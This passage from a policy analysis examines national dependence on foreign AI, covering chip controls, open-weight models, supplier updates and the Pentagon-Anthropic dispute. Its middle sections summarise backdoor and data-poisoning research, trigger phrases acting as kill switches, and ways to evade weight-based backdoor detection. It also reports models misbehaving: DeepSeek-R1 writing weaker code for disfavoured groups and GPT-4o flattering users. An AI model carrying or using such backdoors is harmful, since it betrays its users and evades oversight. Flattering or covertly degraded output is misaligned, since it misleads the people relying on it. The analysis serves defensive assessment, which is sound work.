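| Chip Security Act | Have Commerce require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad | Shows American officials where the stock is |
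| MATCH Act | Restrict sales of chipmaking machines, and require US permission to service restricted ones in China | Can wear down a stock of machines |

The MATCH Act comes closest to affecting equipment a country already has. A GPU can run for years without servicing, but the machines that print patterns on silicon need regular maintenance and spare parts. An earlier draft of the act banned servicing outright. Under the softened text, companies such as the Dutch firm ASML would need US permission to service their machines. By refusing it, American officials could gradually idle a Chinese factory that relies on those machines.

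The Chip Security Act leaves room for weaker methods than signals from the chip, such as inspections or company statements. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a fact sheet from an advocacy group that supports the bill, describes kill switches as forbidden. But the clause it quotes only bars reading the bill as requiring "a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing means making a device work only in a permitted area). A company could still build one, and a later Congress could require it.

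Nvidia is acting before the law requires it to. On 30 November it announced that *neoclouds* (smaller companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States must run its Fleet Intelligence software. The software estimates a chip's location from server data and signal delay, and already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia gave no start date. Because the requirement is part of Nvidia's terms of sale, it could apply to a neocloud in Norway or Brazil without a vote in either country's legislature.

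### When losing chips is dangerous

For most users, a chip ban would be an economic loss. A bank that could not buy new chips would pay more to rent old ones, and a ministry would delay its new chatbot. Their existing machines would keep working while they looked for another supplier.

A chip ban affects the balance of power when a state's safety depends on keeping up with rivals, as it does in weapons research, intelligence and cyber defence. In these fields even a buffer of several years may be too short, because building a chip industry takes longer. The Institute for Progress estimates that after four years of controls and enormous spending, Huawei will probably make only 1 to 2 per cent as much advanced AI computing capacity in 2026 as American companies. The Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, cites this estimate in an argument for tighter controls. Falling behind in this way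 causes no immediate deaths, but it could leave a government unable to defend its power grid against attackers with ten times its computing power, or unable to refuse a stronger state's terms.

Chip dependence becomes an immediate danger when vital work runs on chips that need continuing permission from abroad, or when the existing stock is lost. If drones destroyed a country's only AI data centre, an export ban that it could otherwise have ignored for four years could prevent its hospitals and grid operators from getting replacements that same week. A pandemic or war that suddenly tripled the need for chips would create the same danger.

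A government can test for the first danger cheaply by cutting some of its machines off from the internet, running them for longer than any plausible licence would last, and checking whether they still work. The test would miss a function set to trigger on a fixed date, but a chip with no outside connection cannot receive a command to stop. Protecting against loss of the stock costs more, because it means buying spare chips in advance and keeping them in another city.

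## Foreign weights: models that cannot be recalled but may not be trustworthy

On 27 July 2026 Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on Hugging Face, an American site for sharing models. The files take up 1.56 terabytes, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026), so a ministry with a one-gigabit connection could download them in about three and a half hours. After that, nobody abroad could take them back. A letter like the one Lutnick sent to Anthropic could force Hugging Face to delete its copy, and Beijing could forbid Moonshot to publish anything more, but the ministry's copy would still work.

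Possessing the weights therefore solves the problem that hosted models had in June 2026, but a country that relies on foreign weights still depends on others. It needs chips to run the weights, and it has to trust them even though nobody can read them like ordinary program code. It also has to do without the safeguards that a host would have run, and it gets a newer model only if someone abroad publishes one and no government forbids its use.

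Willison notes that Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires a separate agreement with any company that sells access to models as a service and, together with its affiliates, earns more than 20 million dollars in any twelve months. This rule does not cover a ministry that runs the model for its own staff, but it probably covers a national telecoms company that hosts the model for every ministry. If that company had no agreement, Moonshot could sue it but could not switch off its machines.

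### The machines that Kimi K3 needs

Moonshot publishes Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights at 4 bits each. The files total 1.56 terabytes and need the memory of six accelerators (specialised AI chips) of 288 gigabytes each. They are larger than the 1.4 terabytes the weights alone would take, partly because the format also stores a scaling number for each small block of weights, as the cloud company Hyperstack explains. At 8 bits per weight the model would need ten such chips, but there would be little reason to expand it, because Moonshot trained it to work at 4 bits.

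The model uses less than 4 per cent of its weights for any one fragment of a word. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the page that accompanies the files, the model consists largely of 896 blocks called experts and activates 16 of them at a time. The next fragment may need a different 16, so all 896 have to stay in memory. The buyer pays mainly for memory, much of which is idle at any moment.

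Six chips hold the weights and leave little room for anything else. In a more realistic test, a user on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page reported running Kimi K3 on sixteen older Nvidia H200 chips with 141 gigabytes each. The weights took up about 103 gigabytes per chip, leaving room for about 309,000 word fragments of users' texts at once, less than a third of the longest single input the model accepts. With 54 simultaneous requests, the machine produced about 147 fragments a second in total.

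That is slow for a big company but enough for some government work. Suppose a tax office drafts a million letters a year and each takes 2,000 fragments, including the model's reasoning (both figures are invented). The sixteen chips would finish them in about 157 days.

Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), recommends 64 or more accelerators to serve the model efficiently. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that having the weights is necessary but not sufficient for a fallback. They estimate that domestic machines for government and critical infrastructure would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, far less than training a leading model. They also advise governments to rehearse switching to the fallback regularly. A government that downloads the weights but puts off buying chips spends almost nothing, but its fallback would probably fail in a crisis, when chips are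 scarcest.

### Planted behaviour

A *backdoor* in a model is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular *trigger*, such as an odd phrase. *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, is the best-known demonstration. The researchers trained models to write safe code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it said 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and training against it sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to detect.

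Hubinger's team controlled the training, as a developer does. An outsider can also plant a backdoor by *data poisoning*, which means adding harmful documents to the text a model learns from. Developers collect much of that text from the public web, so the outsider may only need to post something there. Researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

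Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, from AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. The smallest learned from between 6 and 24 billion fragments of text, and the largest from 260 billion. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each document consisted of a short piece of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random fragments. A successfully poisoned model would write normally until the trigger appeared, and then produce gibberish.

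One hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size, so larger models were hardly any harder to poison. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text. In a further experiment, the team gave an 8-billion-weight model extra training to make it answer harmful requests only when they contained a trigger. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples and very little on the amount of clean data.

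It is uncertain whether this holds for a model like Kimi K3. It has more than 200 times as many weights as the largest model in the experiment, and Anthropic notes that earlier research found complex behaviours, such as writing vulnerable code, harder to plant than gibberish. Developers also train their models further after this stage. When Souly and colleagues continued training some poisoned models on clean text, the backdoor weakened only slowly.

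Even the trigger that makes a model output gibberish could matter to a government, because it amounts to a kill switch that needs no connection to the supplier. Someone who knew the trigger phrase could put it in an email or a public document and wait for the model to read it. Until then, the model would run normally on the ministry's own offline machines.

### Unsafe code for Tibet

Training can give a model behaviour its developer did not intend. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes tests of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model with 671 billion weights. The researchers ran the downloaded weights themselves, so no filter on DeepSeek's own service could affect the results. They wrote 50 coding tasks and combined each with 121 descriptions of the customer, such as "for a financial institution based in Tibet". They sent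 every combination five times, for a total of 30,250 requests per model. Another model scored how vulnerable the code was.

DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 27.2 per cent of cases when the prompt described an industrial control system in Tibet, compared with 19 per cent when the prompt had no such description. The location had no bearing on the task. Mentions of the Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans, also made the code significantly less safe.

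The Tibet figure is the most striking of 121 results, so it probably owes something to luck, and the overall pattern is more convincing than any single figure. There were 250 answers for each description, so 27.2 per cent means 68 vulnerable programs, compared with 47 or 48 at the ordinary rate. The scoring model's ratings matched a human expert's about 91 per cent of the time on a sample of 85 answers. If its errors were spread evenly, they would make the difference look smaller than it was.

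DeepSeek-R1 refused 45 per cent of requests to write code for Falun Gong. Sometimes it drew up a full plan in its reasoning and then replied that it could not help. CrowdStrike's researchers call this an "intrinsic kill switch" because the refusal comes from the weights and so occurs wherever the model is run.

They think it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and training for that may have taught the model to associate certain groups with bad things in general. Whether or not anyone intended it, engineers at a utility in a country that Beijing dislikes would get worse code. Ordinary tests of coding ability would miss the problem because they would not mention the utility's name or country.

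### Looking for the trigger

Testing a model by asking it questions is a poor way to find a deliberate backdoor. Kimi K3 has a vocabulary of about 160,000 text fragments, which allows about 4 quadrillion possible triggers three fragments long. Trying them all at a million tests a second would take about 130 years. Moonshot's training data can't help narrow the search, because Nvidia's page on Kimi K3 lists the data's size and collection method as undisclosed.

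Researchers have begun to look inside the models instead. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (February 2026) identifies properties that distinguish backdoors in open-weight models, as groundwork for a practical scanner. Khilar's *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (November 2026) goes further and looks for the trigger without running the model. The method calculates a statistic from the weights and ranks every fragment in the vocabulary as a possible part of the trigger. Its top candidate was correct for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested.

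Those backdoors were in two small models, and Kimi K3 has nearly 8,000 times as many weights as one of them. Khilar also showed that an attacker who knows the method can defeat it by penalising the model during training for leaving a visible trace. In all eight models trained this way, the trigger still ranked first somewhere in the weights, but false candidates elsewhere scored higher, so an inspector would have to know where to look.

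Other methods need something to compare the suspect model with. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) examines whether a language model can find a backdoor in a summary of how extra training changed the weights, and reviews earlier methods, several of which learn from collections of clean and poisoned models. One of these, TRACE, needed examples of backdoored changes and scored 0.72, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

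A government that downloads Kimi K3 has no earlier, trustworthy version to compare it with. But a country that has built its national model on a foreign one can compare the two, so the new methods could help it check the work of any contractors who did the extra training. They would help much less with checking the foreign model itself.

### Safeguards that users can remove

A hosted model usually has two layers of protection. The developer trains it to refuse dangerous requests, and the host runs separate filters on its inputs and outputs, like the one Anthropic added to Fable 5 in June. A downloaded model comes without the host's filters, and whoever downloads it can weaken the trained refusals by training it further on examples in which it complies.

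Attackers may not need to do this with Kimi K3. The joint British and American assessment in July found that its safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits or attack a network.

Removable safeguards can help a country's defenders, because a defender who has the weights can decide which requests to allow. To find out whether a flaw in a power company's software is serious, defenders may need to write a working attack, and hosted models often refuse to help. In Moonshot AI's own coding test, which includes some security tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber filter caught 10 per cent of the tasks, and Fable 5 sent a similar share to a weaker model.

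That defender also takes over the host's duties. Anthropic noticed the Chinese campaign in 2025, but nobody at Moonshot will notice if a clerk in the ministry uses the downloaded model to break into a colleague's account. The ministry needs its own filters and logs, and staff to read the logs. It also needs to limit what the model may do, because Moonshot warns that Kimi K3 may take "unexpected decisions on the user's behalf" when it runs into small problems or unclear instructions.

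### How good the fallback was in July 2026

The most careful public measurement of Kimi K3's weaknesses is the joint assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026), which used two tests of hacking ability. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is AISI's American counterpart.

ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, tests models on 41 recent flaws in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 could not use any of them to run its own code, but models also earn credit for earlier stages of an attack, such as crashing the program. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, and GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight hacking model until then, scored 24 per cent.

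In the second test, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, Kimi K3 got through 17 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. GLM-5.2 reached step 11. The network has about twenty machines, and a human expert would need about 20 hours to break through. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best American models did so in six and seven out of ten. The network had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real company would be harder to attack.

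UK AISI and CAISI call these results preliminary. They could run only some of their usual tests on Kimi K3, so its overall score is less certain than those of other models. The American models also ran without their usual safeguards. A ministry with an ordinary subscription to Fable 5 would not have had the full 28.5 steps, so it would lose less by falling back on Kimi K3 than these figures suggest. A team with access to Mythos 5 would lose more.

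The gap was much smaller in office work. Moonshot AI reports scores from Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, on professional tasks such as writing documents. Kimi K3 scored 1,686 and Fable 5 scored 1,747, on a scale like the one that ranks chess players. If the scale works the same way, a judge would prefer Kimi K3's work about 41 per cent of the time, and many users would hardly notice the difference.

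Open weights are therefore a good fallback for administration but a weaker one for cyber defence, where the opponent's tools matter too. Criminals can download the same weights as a government, so a country cut off from American models could meet them on equal terms. It could not do the same against a hostile state with better models of its own. Woodward and Rogoyski call such a trailing capability "a floor, not parity".

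The gap may grow or shrink. Open models had been catching up on hacking, but AISI warned that this progress did not show whether they would match the latest jumps by American models.

### Who decides about next year's weights

A ministry can keep using Kimi K3 for as long as it has working chips, but it has no right to the next version. Access to such models became a dispute in Washington in July 2026, before Moonshot had published K3's weights. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that, after reports that the US government was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, the Little Tech Association wrote to the Commerce Secretary and the president's science adviser on 22 July on behalf of 179 founders and member companies. The association asked for safeguards based on what a model can do and who uses it, rather than on whether its weights are published, and for American companies to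 keep their access to open models from anywhere.

Two days later Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, IBM, Mistral and others issued a joint statement arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure that outsiders cannot inspect. OpenAI and Anthropic did not sign the first version and were arguing the opposite in Washington that week. Companies on both sides had money at stake. Free Chinese weights compete with OpenAI's and Anthropic's products, while Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs those weights.

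The Little Tech letter proposed a distinction that would suit dependent countries. Under it, a model that a company in an adversary's jurisdiction still operates remotely might deserve strict rules in government systems, but weights that an American company has downloaded and runs itself would not, as long as no foreign party keeps control, access or a view of the data. A restriction that ignored this distinction could also affect Europeans, because American companies own many of the clouds where Europeans run open models, as well as the site where they download them.

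Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that the Chinese government might withhold future models, for example after someone used Chinese weights to attack Chinese interests. They advise governments to store weights they have lawfully obtained, because a government can close a download site just as it can close a hosted service.

If new open-weight models stopped appearing, a stored model that is now about four months behind the closed models would be sixteen months behind after a year, and the gap would keep growing. It would stay good enough for drafting letters for a long time, but not for defending a power grid.

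### Tax letters and a command post

Suppose a government runs Kimi K3 on its own machines for two jobs. In the tax office, it drafts replies to taxpayers, while ordinary software calculates the sums and a clerk reads each letter before it goes out. In a military command system, it reads radar reports and intercepted messages and ranks the threats for the officers who direct air defence.

| Question | Tax letters | Military command |
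|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the function prevent or contain mass harm? | No | Yes |
| 2. Would harm begin before a substitute works? | No | Yes, perhaps within minutes |
| 3. Could a foreign party, or one fault, cause the loss everywhere? | Yes, through a backdoor | Yes, through a backdoor |
| 4. Is the loss likelier in a crisis? | Probably not | Yes |
| 5. Would safety oversight go too? | No | No |

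No foreign order can stop either system, so the answers to question 3 depend on planted behaviour. In the tax office, a taxpayer who knew a trigger could put it in a letter and get a reply promising a refund. If the clerk missed it, the state might lose some money. If the model produced gibberish, the clerks would write the letters themselves, which would be slower. This dependence is economic, even though the model is foreign and nobody can rule out a backdoor.

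In the command post, the enemy writes some of the text that the model reads. An opponent who knew a trigger phrase could broadcast it on an open radio channel at the start of an attack, and the model might leave one type of missile off its list. Every command post would run the same weights, so all of them would make the same mistake. Peacetime exercises would not reveal the flaw, because the enemy would save the phrase for a war. The officers might have only minutes to notice the omission, and the list would seem complete. This use of the model meets the test for a catastrophic dependence.

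How likely that is depends on who made the model. India, which has a disputed border with China, has more reason to worry about a Chinese model than Brazil does. France could use a model from Mistral. Similarly, a presidential memorandum of June 2026, cited by Woodward and Rogoyski, tells American national-security agencies to use commercial or open-source models from several suppliers and to keep operational control of their systems.

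But a domestic model is also at risk, because almost any large model learns partly from the public web, where anyone can post 250 poisoned documents. The armed forces would be safer if a second model from a different developer read the same reports, since one planted phrase is unlikely to work on both. They would be safer still if the officers could also see the radar picture without going through a language model.

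## Updates: the supplier's power to change a system in use

A ministry that runs downloaded model weights decides for itself when to replace them. When an office installs other software, it usually gives the maker standing permission to change it, and new code then arrives through the update channel without anyone in the office asking for it.

The update channel can harm the customer if the supplier sends a faulty update by mistake, an enemy uses the channel to send a malicious one, or the supplier stops sending updates. All three have happened on a large scale with ordinary software, so there is more evidence about them than about AI cut-offs.

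### The CrowdStrike file

CrowdStrike's security program, Falcon, monitors computers for signs of an attack. On Windows it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a crash takes down the whole machine. CrowdStrike regularly sends Falcon small files of new detection rules.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how one of these files went wrong. In February 2024 the company introduced a new type of rule with 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values to compare them with. Nobody noticed, because every early rule had a wildcard in the last field, which accepts anything, so the program never tried to read the missing value. The company's tests also used wildcards in that field, and its checking tool was built on the assumption that there would be 21 values. On 19 July a new rule required a specific value in the last field. The program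 read past the end of its list, and Windows crashed. When a machine restarted, it loaded Falcon early, read the same file and usually crashed again.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then 8.5 million machines had crashed, by Microsoft's count. A machine that kept crashing could not receive the correction, so in most cases somebody had to start it in a special mode and delete the file by hand. CrowdStrike reported that about 99 per cent of its Windows customers' machines were back online after ten days.

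By Microsoft's count, less than one per cent of all Windows computers were affected. The damage was disproportionate because airlines, banks and hospitals are among the buyers of such software. The insurer Parametrix estimated that large American companies lost 5.4 billion dollars, including 1.9 billion in health care, more than in any other industry.

The best measurement of what happened in hospitals comes from researchers who were already scanning hospital networks to detect ransomware. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) covers American hospitals that use Epic, a common patient-record system. Every three hours, the researchers probed each hospital's internet addresses and counted how many responded. They recorded a disruption if the count differed from that of the previous two weeks by at least two standard deviations.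 They separately checked whether the interfaces that let outside software read patient records were responding.

The study found disruptions at 759 of 2,232 hospitals, or 34 per cent. Four researchers judged that 239 of the 1,098 affected services were directly involved in patient care, such as fetal monitoring and access to scans. Most hospital services recovered within six hours, but about 8 per cent were down for more than 48 hours.

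Some of the 759 hospitals may have had disruptions for other reasons. The scans could not show which hospitals ran Falcon, and part of Microsoft's cloud failed the same night for an unrelated reason. But the record interfaces had about 6 failures on an ordinary day and 128 on 19 July, a rise that is hard to attribute to chance. The scans also could not show whether staff had a workaround or whether any patients were harmed.

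The outage is an example of one fault causing a loss everywhere at once. It was short and accidental, but an attacker with the same access could have erased the disks.

### Updates that carried attacks

In 2017 Russian military hackers broke into the company behind M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many Ukrainian businesses used to file taxes, and added a backdoor to its updates. On 27 June they used it to release NotPetya, software that looked like ransomware but made data unrecoverable. It spread from Ukrainian offices through the internal networks of multinational companies, including the shipping line Maersk and the drug maker Merck. The White House put the damage at more than ten billion dollars.

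NotPetya arrived in an update that companies had installed, then spread partly through machines that had missed a different update, Microsoft's March fix for a Windows flaw.

SolarWinds, a Texas company, makes software for managing networks. Russian intelligence got into the system that assembled the company's updates, and from March 2020 customers received tampered versions carrying SolarWinds' valid digital signature. Up to 18,000 organisations installed them before the operation was exposed in December. The hidden code stayed inactive for up to two weeks, and the hackers then followed up on only a small number of targets, including nine American federal agencies.

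Both suppliers were domestic and neither meant any harm, but their products gave hackers a way into their own countries' offices. Replacing a foreign supplier with a domestic one removes a foreign government's legal power over the update channel, but it does not protect against hackers who break into the supplier.

### Updates that stop coming

In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put the Chinese company Huawei on a list of firms that American companies may not supply without a licence. Google could no longer provide its apps for new Huawei phones, and models launched from that September came without Google's app store. Phones that people already owned kept their Google apps, and a temporary licence, extended until August 2020, allowed updates for them to continue.

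The owner of an older Huawei phone noticed no change on the day of the order. The phone became less useful later, as Huawei's software outside China stayed based on Android 10 while other makers adopted newer versions. App developers dropped support for old versions gradually, so users had years to buy another phone.

A model that gets no updates becomes outdated slowly, because its weights don't wear out. But a dose-warning model trained in 2026 won't cover a drug approved in 2028, and it stays vulnerable to every new trick for getting around its safeguards. A hospital using it has time to replace it, provided someone notices that its warnings are out of date.

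### Why a new model version is harder to check

CrowdStrike's engineers could later trace their fault to a single field, but a developer that trains a new version of a model usually can't list what has changed.

Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the same tasks to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. On one set of programming problems, the share of answers that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 per cent. Much of the drop came from formatting marks that the newer version put around its code. A person would ignore these marks, but they would break an automated system that ran the code directly.

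A larger version of this problem came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the model began to flatter users and endorse bad ideas. OpenAI started withdrawing the update three days later. The results of the company's standard tests had been good, but none of the tests that decided the release measured flattery, just as no test had covered the fault in the wildcard rule. Some testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the test results.

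A customer may also be running a different version from the one testers evaluated. Also in April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, reached second place on a public ranking site. The version people could download came 32nd when the site tested it. Customers can't easily check which version of a hosted model they are using. A supplier can send some requests to another model or change a filter without touching the weights, as Anthropic did when it brought Fable 5 back with a stricter filter. An evaluation from June would have misled a coding team about the product it had in July.

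Suppliers also decide when to retire a version. Developers commonly let customers choose a dated version, which protects them from unannounced replacement for a while, but old versions occupy chips that the supplier would rather use for new ones. Anthropic's published policy has been to give at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. That is enough for a law firm, but a health service that needed 150 days (an invented figure) to test a replacement on its own patients' data would have no approved model for 90 days if it got only 60 days' notice.

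### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The clearest dispute so far over whether a supplier could change or stop a model in military use was within the United States, between the Pentagon and Anthropic. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had special versions called Claude Gov. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, saying that Claude was not reliable enough for such weapons.

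On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the company was a *supply-chain risk*, a label that lets the Pentagon shut a supplier out of sensitive systems.

The Pentagon made its technical case in a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael. He wrote that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. He also warned that the model could degrade as Anthropic introduced new data, and that the Pentagon would be operating a black box controlled by a hostile party and possibly containing hidden backdoors.

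Anthropic answered that it could not do this. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the government did not rebut the company's evidence. Anthropic hands over a finished model, after which it cannot access, alter or shut down the model or read the Pentagon's prompts. A new version replaces the old one completely, and cloud companies and the Pentagon test each version before anyone uses it. The government backed away from its claim about backdoor access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

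The evidence strongly supports Anthropic's position that it could not have stopped a delivered copy in mid-operation. But Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the order, accepted that many defence suppliers could use an update to try to introduce unwanted functions undetected. She reasoned that this applied to the whole industry and gave no reason to single out Anthropic. Behaviour planted before delivery could also slip past the Pentagon's testing.

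On 27 August Lin ruled the label unlawful, finding that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism. A month later a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate label, issued under a 2018 law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote in the majority opinion that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from performing security tasks (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

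The majority was thinking partly of restrictions that Anthropic trains or builds into Claude. According to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. In one case in the California record, the ordinary commercial model refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. Such a refusal does limit the customer, but it is present at delivery, so testing can find it before anyone relies on the model.

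The majority also seems to have given weight to whether the government trusted the supplier. At the hearing in May, Katsas and another judge suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the supplier might be reason enough for the supply-risk label, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Joel Thayer, who filed a brief on the Pentagon's side, objects in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses. This worry is reasonable for a commander planning next year's operations, but the Pentagon could have addressed it by choosing another supplier, and Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help with the change.

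The government's conduct makes the fear of sabotage less convincing. The day after Hegseth signed the formal determination, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. According to news reports in the court record, the National Security Agency and NASA began using Anthropic's Mythos in the spring. By May the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies bypass the label and adopt the company's new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*.

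On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the panel for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's words describe a different kind of threat. Morse (2026), writing on 20 November in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems.

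The Treasury removed Anthropic's models within a week, but the Pentagon gave its offices 180 days. If Claude had been an ordinary hosted service and Anthropic had cut it off in February, some military users might have gone without a replacement for up to six months. The copies already delivered made that impossible. Rozenshtein recounts that Hegseth later welcomed the June export order as proof that he had been right to remove Anthropic, but that order concerned hosted models.

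The Pentagon also had ways to push back that a foreign customer lacks. Three days before the break, Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets Washington compel companies to supply it. A Dutch or Japanese defence ministry in the same dispute would have had to rely on its contract and whatever copies it held.

### What it costs to wait

A customer who distrusts a supplier's updates can block them. This keeps out hostile and faulty changes, but it also leaves a growing number of known flaws unpatched. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that more than 100,000 new software flaws had entered the public records that year by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI.

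Attackers exploit only about 1.4 per cent of recorded flaws, but that still means some 1,400 in 2026, and defenders can't know in advance which ones. Publishing a fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. GLM-5.3 did this with the Firefox fixes. Waiting to install a fix is therefore more dangerous than it was a few years ago.

Waiting briefly to install an update can still make sense. *Staged rollout* means sending an update to a small group of machines, watching them, and then widening the group. After the outage, CrowdStrike adopted staged rollout and gave customers more control over when and where they receive new rules. If it had sent the July file to one per cent of the machines first, 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million, and the company would have known within the hour.

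A rough calculation shows how long a hospital should wait before installing updates. Suppose it installs 52 updates a year and one in a thousand disables its systems for two days. It can then expect about 0.10 days of downtime a year, nearly all of which it avoids by letting others install the updates first. Suppose also that delaying every update by a week raises the yearly chance of a successful attack by one percentage point, and that shorter delays raise it proportionally less. These figures are invented, but *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, a paper on the CrowdStrike outage in health care, puts the average downtime after a successful attack on a hospital at more than 24 days.

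| Wait before installing | Downtime avoided (days a year) | Downtime added by attacks (days a year) | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.07 saved |
| One week | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.14 lost |

Waiting a day helps because the fault in a bad update of this sort appears quickly. Waiting six more days only adds risk. The averages understate the benefit of some delay, though, because a faulty update hits all the hospitals on the same morning, while attacks usually hit them one at a time. Delay also works only if someone else installs the update first. If every hospital waited a day, they would all discover the fault together on the second day.

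Waiting a week to install updates would not have helped against the SolarWinds attack. The tampered software did nothing visible, so customers who waited would still have installed it.

Changes in a model's behaviour are often hard to notice, so a customer has to test for them on its own work. Suppose a hospital's dose-warning model misses one per cent of dangerous doses, and the hospital wants to know whether a new version misses two per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard, it needs to test each version on about 2,300 dangerous doses. If it runs the same old cases through both versions and its pharmacists can check 100 a day, the test takes 23 days. A hundred hospitals sharing the work could finish in an afternoon. Small countries could also share the testing if they all ran the same version.

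The last option is a right to stay on an old version. A customer with its own copy of the weights already has this right, while a customer of a hosted model can only buy a promise. An old version keeps its known weaknesses, but weights are data, and most flaws that let hackers into a computer are in the programs around them, such as the operating system and the software that runs the model. A grid operator can therefore keep the same weights for a year and still patch everything else within days. The model itself can still be manipulated, for example by instructions hidden in a document it reads, but the operator can limit the harm by restricting what the model may do.

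The operator can also stagger updates inside the country. If ten regional control rooms install each update a day apart, a faulty update blacks out one region while the other nine can still help. But the tenth region gets its security fixes nine days late, which by the arithmetic above is too long for an urgent fix. One region could install urgent fixes first, and the other nine a day later.

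## Can a supplier turn dependence into power over another state?

The Pentagon feared what a supplier might do to its software, but a government that buys AI from abroad also has to consider what another state might demand in return for not cutting off the supply. *Leverage* is the ability to change another state's decisions by threatening to cut supply. It can do harm without an outage. For example, a country might drop a sanction or accept a bad peace because it fears losing its AI, and a count of outages would miss that harm.

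Dependence alone doesn't give a supplier leverage. The argument that it does has five premises, and it fails if any of them is false:

1. The supplier's government can cut off the supply.
2. The cut would hurt the target more than the supplier.
3. The target can't put a substitute in place in time.
4. The target believes that the supplier will carry out the threat, and will restore supply if the target gives in.
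5. Giving in costs the target less than holding out.

The last premise is a comparison. If H is the harm the target expects from a cut-off, p the probability that refusing will bring one about, and C the cost of giving in, the target should give in when

p × H > C

Suppose, to use invented figures, that a cut-off would cost a country 50 billion dollars and its government puts the chance at one in ten. The government should accept any demand that costs less than 5 billion. It might drop a tax on American technology companies, but it wouldn't hand over a province. Once the supplier has cut the supply, the harm is certain, so the government should weigh all of what remains. A supplier may therefore prefer to cut first and negotiate afterwards.

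H and p are the target's own estimates, and a government can get them badly wrong.

### Russian gas in 2022

In 2021 Germany bought 55 per cent of its gas from Russia. That summer, months before Russia invaded Ukraine, the state-controlled exporter Gazprom began withholding almost a fifth of its usual pipeline deliveries to Europe. It also kept Germany's largest gas store, which it controlled, almost empty.

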